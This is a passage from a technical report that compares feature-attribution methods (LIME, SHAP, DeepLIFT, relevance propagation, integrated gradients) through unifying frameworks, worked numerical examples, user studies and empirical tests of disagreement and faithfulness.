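Unlike the additive form, the framework also requires that $f_x(S)$ not depend on the values of the removed features. Covert and colleagues point out that LIME's procedure for tables breaks this condition, because it counts a feature as missing only if the replacement falls in a different bin. Suppose a model outputs 1 for people aged 38 to 50, who make up one quartile, and 0 for everyone else. For a 42-year-old, a "missing" age always comes from the other three quartiles, so the average output is 0. For a 30-year-old, one of the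 three remaining quartiles is 38 to 50, so the average is 1/3. If the replacement did not depend on the person's own age, both averages would be 1/4. (These and the other worked numbers below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.) Covert and colleagues still count LIME for tables as a member, so they do not enforce the condition strictly.

The framework by Covert and colleagues includes four of the six methods in the 2017 paper: LIME, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence. It does not include DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. Covert and colleagues mention both as background and cite the 2017 paper for their relation to SHAP, but do not explain why they are absent.

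Networks A and B compute the same function, so a network that subtracts B's output from A's returns 0 for every input. Replacing its features with other values changes nothing, and every summary of those changes is zero. But at the input (3, 1), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the two features scores of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, so it gives them (−0.5, 0.5) for the combined network.

Relevance propagation's alpha-beta rule fails on an even simpler case, the linear model $2x_1-x_2$. With $\beta=0$, it gives the second feature a score of 0 at both (2, 1) and (2, 0.5). Replacing a feature in a linear model has no effect on average only if the average replacement equals the feature's own value. The average replacement would therefore have to be 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the second, which is impossible for a single replacement rule unless it depends on the value it is supposed to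 remove.

Of the three methods whose grouping was new in 2017, only LIME belongs to the later class. The later framework sets a real condition on what "missing" means, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not meet it. Their exclusion does not contradict the 2017 claim.

### What the mapping hides

The older Shapley methods look nearly identical in the 2017 paper because they share a formula, but they differ in the removal framework. Shapley regression values require retraining the model, and they explain its performance over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. For Shapley sampling values, Covert and colleagues list a 2010 version that draws each missing value uniformly from the feature's range, whereas Lundberg and Lee described draws from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence samples each missing feature independently, using that feature's values in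 the data.

SHAP itself comes in two versions. Lundberg and Lee's definition, the expected output given the known features, amounts to conditional removal:

$$f_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal, which keeps the known features and takes the missing ones from random rows of the data, whether or not the combination makes sense:

$$f_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

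Here $X$ is a random input and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. According to Covert and colleagues, marginal removal is the default in the SHAP software.

Suppose a hospital dataset records fever in two columns that always agree, and 20% of patients have a fever. A model uses only the first column, outputting 10 if it contains a 1 and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a fever, both columns contain a 1, so the model outputs 10. The table below gives the Shapley values for this prediction under five removal rules.

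| Removal rule | Neither column known | First only | Second only | Both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | (10, 0) |
| Draw 0 or 1 with equal probability | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | (5, 0) |
| Marginal | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | (8, 0) |
| Conditional | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (4, 4) |
| Retrain without the missing columns | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (4, 4) |

(The last row assumes that the true outcome is 10 with a fever and 0 without, and that each retrained model learns this.)

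The model ignores the second column, but conditional removal still gives it half the credit because its value reveals the value of the first. Covert and colleagues note that conditional removal always gives perfectly correlated features equal scores.

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper gives no basis for choosing between these rows, because each row uses the Shapley value of its own outputs. People can apply the same formula to many different games, a problem summed up in Sundararajan and Najmi's title, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In the fever example, an auditor asking whether the model uses the second column could get "no" or "as much as the first", and both answers would be based on Shapley values.

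Marginal and conditional removal can yield the same Shapley values even for dependent features, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two agree only for independent features is slightly too strong. If the model instead outputs $10x_1x_2$ for the same patients, both methods give (4, 4) with a base value of 2, because the two columns play identical roles. Quantitative Input Influence gives (4.8, 4.8) with a base value of 0.4, because it draws the columns separately and so creates artificial patients whose columns differ.

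### Can one rule out the other removals?

Covert and colleagues give an argument for conditional removal that addresses the gap Theorem 1 leaves open. They treat $f_x(S)$ as an estimate of the outcome given only the features in $S$, and they require the estimates for different sets to be consistent with each other under the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional average meets this requirement while agreeing with the model when every feature is present. In the fever example, every patient with a 1 in the second column also has a 1 in the first, so the estimate from the second column alone has to be 10, but marginal removal gives 2.

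Some other rules satisfy the requirement for a different distribution. Quantitative Input Influence satisfies it for a distribution in which all features are independent. Covert and colleagues also say that replacing features with fixed values satisfies it for a distribution that puts all its probability on those values. That seems generous, since the input being explained would usually have zero probability under that distribution.

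If the model is the best possible predictor, the scores from conditional removal can be interpreted in terms of information. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, for example, the average performance with the features in $S$ equals, up to a constant, the mutual information between those features and the outcome. Retraining also approximates conditional removal, although this was not obvious from its inventors' descriptions.

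The result depends on treating the outputs as estimates about patients. Someone who wants to know how the model computes its output has no reason to accept that premise, and may prefer marginal removal because it assigns zero to a column the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues concede this. They think conditional removal is useful for detecting bias, where a sensitive attribute may influence predictions through other features, but may confuse users in other cases. They also cite psychological studies of blame, which found that people would rather imagine likely alternatives than unlikely ones. Those studies are evidence about how people think and don't settle what a missing feature should mean.

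### Explanations as local fits

Using the removal framework, Covert and colleagues also show that LIME's regression, without a penalty, reproduces several simpler methods when its weights are changed. Weighting only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing gives the leave-one-out scores exactly. Weighting only the empty input and the inputs with a single feature gives the effect of adding each feature alone. In the sickness example, the leave-one-out scores are (−3, −3), the scores for adding each feature alone are (5, 5), and the Shapley kernel gives (1, 1).

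Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, reports that Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) unified LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients as local function approximations. The general idea is to choose a simple model $g$ that has the smallest average loss over a neighbourhood of the input:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim N_x}\bigl[\ell(f,g,z)\bigr].$$

The neighbourhood $N_x$ is a distribution over inputs, and the loss $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ at $z$. Using on/off samples and a weighted squared error gives LIME or Kernel SHAP.

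Gradient methods need a different loss. For integrated gradients, the neighbourhood is the straight line from the reference to the input, and the loss is the squared distance between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. If $g$ is linear, its gradient is constant, and the average loss is smallest when that gradient equals the average gradient of $f$ along the line. Multiplying each component of this average by the change in the corresponding feature from the reference to the input gives integrated gradients.

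Han and co-authors use this view to show a no-free-lunch result, that no explanation method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. In the sickness example, the earlier explanation with a base value of 8 fits the inputs around the patient with both symptoms but doesn't fit someone with neither. An explanation with a base value of 0 and scores of 5 is exact around the person with neither symptom but wrong by 8 for the patient with both.

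No additive $g$ can match the model on every input, because its output with both symptoms plus its output with neither must equal the sum of its two outputs with one symptom. For the model, those sums are 2 and 10. The sizes of the four errors must therefore total at least 8, so at least one error is 2 or more. A base value of 2 and a score of 1 for each symptom achieve this minimum, with an error of 2 on every input. LIME gives these values when all its weights are equal.

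The local approximation framework constrains the methods it includes. If a model is already additive, a fit without a penalty should recover it exactly, provided the neighbourhood contains enough different inputs. The alpha-beta rule fails this test on $2x_1-x_2$, and DeepLIFT fails it on the network that always returns 0. Like the removal framework, this one includes LIME but not the propagation rules.

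It also replaces the question of which method is right with the more useful question of which inputs the explanation should cover. Users still have to answer that themselves, but the neighbourhood seems more practical to argue about than axioms. A doctor can say whether an explanation should compare a patient with similar patients or with healthy people, but probably has no view on the consistency axiom.

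### Sharing out interactions

Gevaert and Saeys narrow the removal framework to attribution methods and make it more precise. They show that removing groups of features always leads to a decomposition of the model into a sum of effects, one for each set of features, and that every valid additive decomposition arises this way. For on/off outputs, inclusion and exclusion give the effect of a set $S$:

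$$J(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}f_x(L).$$

Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend. In the sickness example, each symptom has an effect of 5, and the pair has an effect of $2-5-5+0=-8$. The only remaining choice in a removal-based attribution method is how much of each effect to give to each feature. Gevaert and Saeys prove that any such method is a value of some cooperative game (possibly after adding a constant), even if it was not designed with games in mind. Their lists of examples, which they do not claim to be complete, include methods related to LIME but neither DeepLIFT nor relevance propagation.

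Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, reach the same effects by another route and do include the propagation methods. They write the network as a Taylor series around a baseline, a sum of products of the features' distances from it, and collect all the terms that involve the same features. Terms with only one feature make up its independent effect $\psi(j)$, and terms with several make up the interaction effect $J(S)$. Every attribution is then a weighted sum,

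$$a_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_S w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

Deng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises study rooms by computing $3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$ from on/off features. The book has an independent effect of 3, and all three objects share an interaction effect of 2. They calculate that the Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the interaction, while occlusion, which is leave-one-out for single inputs, gives it 3 plus all of the interaction. The table below extends this to other rules for an image that contains all three objects.

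| Rule | Share of a $k$-feature interaction for each participant | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total (model: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| LIME, factorising weights, $p=2/3$ | $p^{k-1}$ | 3.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 5.67 |
| Shapley | $1/k$ | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

This shows that the rules all treat independent effects the same way and differ only in how they treat interactions. It also explains two earlier results about LIME. For LIME's scores to add up to the right total, the $k$ participants' shares of an interaction must add up to 1. That requires $p=1/2$ for pairs but about 0.58 for triples, so no single $p$ works for every model. Averaging $p^{k-1}$ over every $p$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/k$, which is why averaging the weighted Banzhaf index yields the Shapley value.

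Deng and colleagues' survey of attribution methods covers the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, deep Taylor decomposition, both DeepLIFT rules and Deep SHAP. It mentions LIME only as a member of the 2017 class of additive feature attribution methods, though LIME fits the equation when its weights factorise.

The equation alone excludes very little, because with free weights it can produce any score as long as at least one effect is not zero. The invented score of 40 for fever, for example, is eight times its independent effect. Deng and colleagues argue that a system that unifies more methods is more likely to capture what matters in them, but the additive form suggests otherwise.

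Under Deng and colleagues' three principles of faithful attribution, a feature must receive all of its own independent effect, an interaction effect must go only to the features involved, and those features' shares must add up to the whole effect. They report that the Shapley value, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfy all three.

With two features, the principles allow every pair of scores that adds up to 2. If fever gets a share $w$ of the interaction, the scores are $5-8w$ for fever and $-3+8w$ for cough, so even (100, −98) is allowed, with $w=-11.875$. Requiring shares between 0 and 1 limits fever's score to between −3 and 5, the same range that a constrained regression with positive weights allows. With three features, the principles are stricter because they rule out a nonzero score for a feature that the model ignores. This excludes the LIME weighting that gave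 such a feature 1/15.

The basic relevance rule does not satisfy them. On one of the two sickness networks, it gives each symptom a score of −3, which counts the whole interaction of −8. On the other network, which has the same on/off outputs, it gives fever −11, which counts the interaction twice.

For DeepLIFT, there is a problem with what the effects refer to. The network that always returns 0 has no independent effects and no interactions, so any weighted sum of them is zero, while Rescale's scores are −0.5 and 0.5. The equation therefore can't describe DeepLIFT in terms of the whole network's effects. It can still hold for the step from one layer to the next, and Deng and colleagues do distinguish the propagation methods by their rules for passing scores between adjacent layers. But then "DeepLIFT satisfies the principles" is a statement about each step. The same statement about the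 Shapley value concerns the whole model, and good behaviour at each step doesn't guarantee it for the whole, as Deep SHAP already showed. (ReLU networks have no Taylor series in the strict sense, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation to the ReLU to justify the analysis.)

The principles also don't determine which of the methods that satisfy them is best. For the network that computes the maximum of 5 and 4, the Shapley values are (3, 2), whereas DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give (5, 0). Deng and colleagues add a way to locate this difference, which lies in how the methods divide the interaction of −4 between the two inputs.

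### Frameworks from 2026

The newest frameworks range from a classification scheme to a theorem. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes how any explanation is produced in terms of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional later analysis, and combining the results. The framework covers LIME and SHAP, as well as counterfactuals, rules, arguments and explanations by language models. It seems to exclude few methods, if any, and assigning these roles to a method implies nothing about its scores.

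Zhong presents the comparison as a test of what the framework can describe, and adds that fitting a method into it does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understands it. The framework's benefit is a record of where each claim came from and which assumptions it needs, which could help when an explanation passes through several steps, such as a counterfactual guided by SHAP scores.

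Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy stays closer to the mathematics. It organises methods by five choices: what an absent feature means, what the reference is, which path leads from the reference to the input, which distribution the perturbed inputs come from, and which conservation rule applies. The taxonomy lists LIME as an example under the perturbation distribution, relevance propagation under the conservation rule, and DeepLIFT under both the reference and the conservation rule. LIME and relevance propagation therefore have no listed choice in common. This seems more accurate than describing all three methods with a single equation, but it makes the taxonomy more a list of differences than a unification.

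The taxonomy's choices also constrain a method less than they appear to. The taxonomy describes the conservation rule by the question "What quantity is propagated?" DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules propagate the same quantity from the same reference, yet they give different scores for the maximum of 5 and 4. If the conservation rule must also include every detail of how a network divides the quantity, stating the rule amounts to stating the whole method. Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions avoids this problem. In the fever example, one line stating the removal rule would explain why two sets of Shapley values differ.

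Fanale's framework is the only one of the three with a theorem about which methods belong. It writes a feature's score as a weighted average of changes in the model's output,

$$\phi_i=\int_Q w(q)\,\Delta_i(f,x,x',q)\,d\mu(q),$$

where $x'$ is the reference and $q$ ranges over whatever the method averages over, such as sets of features for SHAP or points on a path for integrated gradients. Using the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions, Fanale proves that any attribution that is additive, linear and continuous in the model has this form, and that the form is unique for each feature once one fixes the space $Q$.

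Linearity excludes some well-known methods. Fanale names attention maps, smoothed saliency methods and the standard version of Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions and sets negative values to zero at the end. The class includes SHAP and integrated gradients, but it includes LIME only if LIME keeps all the features. If a user limits the explanation to one feature, LIME scores $3z_1'$ as (3, 0) and $2z_2'$ as (0, 2), but it scores their sum as (3, 0), when linearity requires (3, 2).

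The same test keeps out the propagation methods, which are missing from Fanale's list. A linear rule must give zero scores to a model that always returns 0, and Rescale does not. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$ gives the first feature 4 for the model $2x_1$ at (2, 1), but 3 for $2x_1-x_2$, although the added term doesn't involve that feature. (Fanale also says that the removal framework covers integrated gradients, but that method is not among its 26 members. It depends on the model's behaviour between present and missing, which removal never observes.)

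Membership in this class has limited consequences because linear rules can differ in almost every other respect, as Faigle and Grabisch's results already suggested. Fanale acknowledges that the ability to encode methods this way is not the novel contribution. The paper also introduces a method that combines Shapley's averaging over sets with a path like that of integrated gradients. For models made up of products of features, Fanale proves that this method gives an interaction among $d$ features only $1/d$ of its true total.

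In the sickness example, if the model is $5x_1+5x_2-8x_1x_2$, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give (1, 1), which adds up to the output of 2. The combined method counts only half of the −8 and divides that half equally, so it gives (3, 3), which adds up to 6. Its attributions therefore don't add up to the output, even though those of the two rules it combines do. Writing the rules in the same form didn't prevent this error, but it helped Fanale calculate it.

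## Experiments that compare the grouped methods

The later frameworks compare formulas. That leaves open how far apart the methods' scores are on a trained model, and whether scores closer to Shapley values serve users better. Lundberg and Lee tested this in 2017 with two user studies and an experiment on handwritten digits. Other researchers have since measured how often the methods disagree, and a theorem from 2022 limits what some of the scores can reveal about a model. (Worked numbers in this section are own calculations unless a source is named.)

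### Two stories put to people

Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to divide an outcome among its causes. Thirty people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Fifty-two people read about three men whose joint profit depended on the highest score among them. The men answered five, four and zero questions correctly, so the profit was $5.

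The man with no correct answers never raises the best score, so his Shapley value is 0. The other two are in the same position as the inputs 5 and 4 to the earlier network that computes a maximum. Those inputs have Shapley values of 3 and 2, so the split is (3, 2, 0). The same split can be found without averaging over orders. Either of the two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally, and the man with five correct answers gets the last dollar.

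Lundberg and Lee compared each method's output with people's most common answer and found that SHAP matched it much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT did. One NIPS reviewer of their paper wrote that the SHAP values "accord perfectly with human intuition" in these examples, so the most common answers were presumably (1, 1) and (3, 2, 0). The table shows the results of applying several rules to the profit story.

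| Rule | Five correct | Four correct | None correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, 2016 rule for maximum units | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| LIME, weights halve with each missing man | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 3.67 |
| LIME, all weights equal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

If LIME weights all samples equally, its scores match the common answer in both stories, although its base value is wrong (1 instead of 0 for the profit). The studies are therefore evidence against a kernel that favours nearby samples, but much weaker evidence against LIME's regression itself.

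The same reviewer complained that the cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP". That seems fair for the sickness example, because the two symptoms are interchangeable and anyone who treats them alike and divides up the whole score will answer (1, 1). Asking people to divide up the output also builds in local accuracy, which LIME was not designed to satisfy. The profit story is a better test, since giving everything to the best player would also be a reasonable answer. But dividing joint earnings is the problem the Shapley value was invented to solve, and people's sense of a fair wage may not apply to the pixels of an image. We also can't tell from the most common answer how many people gave it.

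The same reviewer's counterexample, the image filter that stays inactive, can be reduced to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-2x_2-1)$ at the input (1, 1), with missing features set to zero. The output is 0 both at this input and when both features are missing, but the first feature alone would produce 1, so the Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and relevance propagation give both features 0, which is what the reviewer expected a person to say. I think the Shapley values have some basis here, since removing the second feature would activate the neuron, but few people would ask about that when the neuron is inactive.

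The revisions satisfied the reviewer, but the main text of the published paper still has only the two stories and doesn't discuss silent neurons.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

For the digit test, Lundberg and Lee compared the original DeepLIFT, a version revised to approximate Shapley values better, Kernel SHAP and LIME. They used a trained convolutional network from the DeepLIFT paper and 20 random images. They used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels, about 157 of 784, whose removal should turn an 8 into a 3. They then masked those pixels and recorded the change in log odds, a measure of how probable one class is relative to another in the network's output. They report that estimates closer to SHAP values did better.

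The submitted version omitted LIME. Lundberg and Lee had argued that its standard implementation groups pixels into patches, which doesn't suit small digits. The reviewer replied that Kernel SHAP and LIME differ only in their kernel, so Lundberg and Lee could have adapted their own code. The published version includes LIME with one entry per pixel and uses 50,000 samples each for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

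The result is some evidence for Shapley values, but it comes from only 20 images, one pair of digits and one network. The four methods also explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the last linear layer, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's output. Finally, masking 157 pixels together changes the image a lot. That should favour scores that average over images with many pixels missing, as Shapley values do, over scores designed to describe small changes.

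The methods also differ in running time, which the reviewer had asked the paper to discuss. Using 50,000 samples takes much more computation than DeepLIFT's single backward pass.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said that they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Twenty-four thought that the sizes of scores from different methods can't be compared directly, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP's scores add up to a probability. This is awkward for the unification, because the additive form puts both sets of scores into one equation, while most of the interviewees didn't treat them as the same kind of number.

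The data scientists looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
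- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two orderings.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

None of the six measures depends on the size of the scores. In the profit story, the Shapley values (3, 2, 0) and LIME's scores (2.33, 1.33, 0) agree perfectly on all of them, although only the Shapley values add up to the profit. In the sickness example, LIME's scores of −1/3 and the Shapley values of 1 have full feature agreement but no sign agreement.

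Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to data on 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features) and 1,000 loan applicants (with 20 features), to 127,600 news sentences, and to photographs. They didn't run DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, but one of the gradient methods, gradient times input, equals the basic relevance propagation rule on ReLU networks. The results for the defendants therefore give some evidence about that rule too, except for how it treats the output layer.

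For the neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP can't have contributed to this, because with seven features it evaluated all 128 on/off combinations. Feature agreement was higher, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random sets of five share 71% of their features on average.

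On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was about 0.2 to 0.4. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. This fits the earlier finding that LIME with its default image kernel is close to the Banzhaf value, which, like the Shapley value, averages marginal contributions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

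In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the defendants. In 68% of the responses, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, they picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation shown, so people evidently chose Kernel SHAP partly for its theorem, whether or not the theorem improves its explanations.

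Methods that disagree on single predictions can still agree on average. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) ranked the channels of medical recordings by overall importance and found a correlation of 0.93 between DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. Agreement on the detailed patterns was still fairly low for some channels that ranked high overall. The choice between the two methods may therefore matter more when explaining one patient's result than when identifying which channels are important in general.

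Tests of stability have given mixed results. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP much less robust than DeepLIFT on the same neural network, and left both out of its main analysis. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a fairness test that takes explanations as its input was more stable with SHAP than with LIME. Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a method, because one that always returned 40 for fever and −3 for cough would be perfectly stable even when those values were wrong.

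### The methods side by side on images

*Playing the Network Backward* includes one of the few recent comparisons that cover LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP. The comparison uses 565 test photographs with outlines of the main object, two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. DeepLIFT ran only on the convolutional networks. The table gives some of the results for the transformer.

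| Method | Share of attribution inside the object | Top-scoring spot inside the object | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Largest change under noise (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
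| Kernel SHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 | 6.71 |

Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the network's score for the class, here over the first 20% of the steps. A fast drop suggests the method found pixels the network relies on. All three relevance rules beat Kernel SHAP on this measure, even though one of them, the alpha-beta rule, doesn't return the right scores for a linear model.

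On the two convolutional networks, relevance propagation rules again did best at pixel flipping. LIME, Kernel SHAP and class activation mapping methods were among the best at placing their highest scores inside the object. DeepLIFT did not lead on either test. The methods thus split roughly as they do in the removal framework, with LIME and Kernel SHAP in one group and the propagation rules in the other.

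I would be careful about reading this as evidence against Shapley values. Kernel SHAP estimated its scores from about 2,200 samples and gave one score to each of roughly 80 patches, whereas the relevance rules score single pixels. The patches also help it in the second column, because a hit needs only one pixel of the top patch to lie inside the object. The gamma rule and AttnLRP used settings tuned on separate images, while Kernel SHAP and LIME used fixed settings. LIME and Kernel SHAP also filled removed patches differently, so any gap between them reflects that choice as well as the kernel. Pixel flipping ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so a patch that counts strongly against the class would be removed early, which should raise the class score.

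None of these measures shows whether a method has found what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to which animal was shown. In another version, half of each had it, and in a third none did. Networks trained with the clue used it. They scored 92 when the clue was there and 79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

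Clark and colleagues then applied Gradient SHAP, two relevance rules and two other methods to all the networks. Every method gave the watermarked area much more weight than the same area without a watermark, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all.

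Networks trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse on watermarked images, falling from 90 to 87 when half the images had one. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, and the scores may still be accurate. But someone looking for a misleading clue in the training data would get nearly the same map from a network that had learned the clue and one that hadn't. A Shapley-based method and two relevance rules share this problem, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right.

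### Complete scores and small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a feature's score can reveal about the effect of changing that feature slightly. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy with the model's average output over the references as the base value. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. (This is a narrower use of "linear" than in the results of Faigle and Grabisch.) Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP with marginal removal. SHAP with conditional removal is not linear, since it gave half the credit to an unused copy of the fever column.

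Models that depend on only one feature show why these properties cause trouble. Linearity and completeness together give every other feature a score of 0, so the feature the model uses must get the whole difference between the output and the base value. Suppose that feature's value is 1 and its reference value is 0. Each model below outputs 0 at the reference.

| Model for $x$ between 0 and 1.2 | Score at $x=1$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
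|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| $4x$ up to 0.5, then $3-2x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $4x$ up to 0.5, then $4-4x$ | 0 | Output falls steeply |

A score of 1 is compatible with any effect, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that changing the feature is harmless. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for networks that use only this feature, because its scores also have to add up to the difference from the reference. The gradients are 1, 0, −2 and −4, so they correctly describe the effect of the small change.

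Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result the same way, by constructing a model that has any given behaviour near the explained input and any given score. They assume that the feature varies continuously around its value, with some of the references outside the interval of interest. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to bend outside that interval, as ReLU networks can.

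Now suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether a model behaves in one way or another, say whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models of one kind, and sensitivity the lowest over all models of the other kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

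A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, so no use of the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem isn't limited to worst-case models, which training may rarely produce. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they show that the score and the slope at $x=1$ have different signs 25% to 50% of the time, given a condition on the references. They also tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each and 20 test examples. They varied each studied feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets,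 but every method was close to guessing on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran LIME on small random changes to the numerical values, so its scores were slopes. LIME falls outside Definition 1 when used this way, and its success here is therefore not evidence in favour of the additive class.

A better defence is that Shapley values were meant to account for the gap between a prediction and a base value, not to predict small changes, and the theorem doesn't show that they account for that gap badly. But people do use them to predict such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and co-authors, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival results.

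This counts against local accuracy as a selling point. The theorem includes the exact sum among its premises because the sum forces the scores to carry information about a reference that may be far from the input. The gradient doesn't have to satisfy this sum, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem also wouldn't apply if the references were very close to the explained input, but the scores would then no longer explain the difference from an average prediction.

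Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then testing the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to a feature, one can run the model with several values of that feature. In one of their settings, where the output can't change faster than the feature does, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% response to a 5% change, by their formula. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 runs. In the sickness example, one extra run without the fever is enough.
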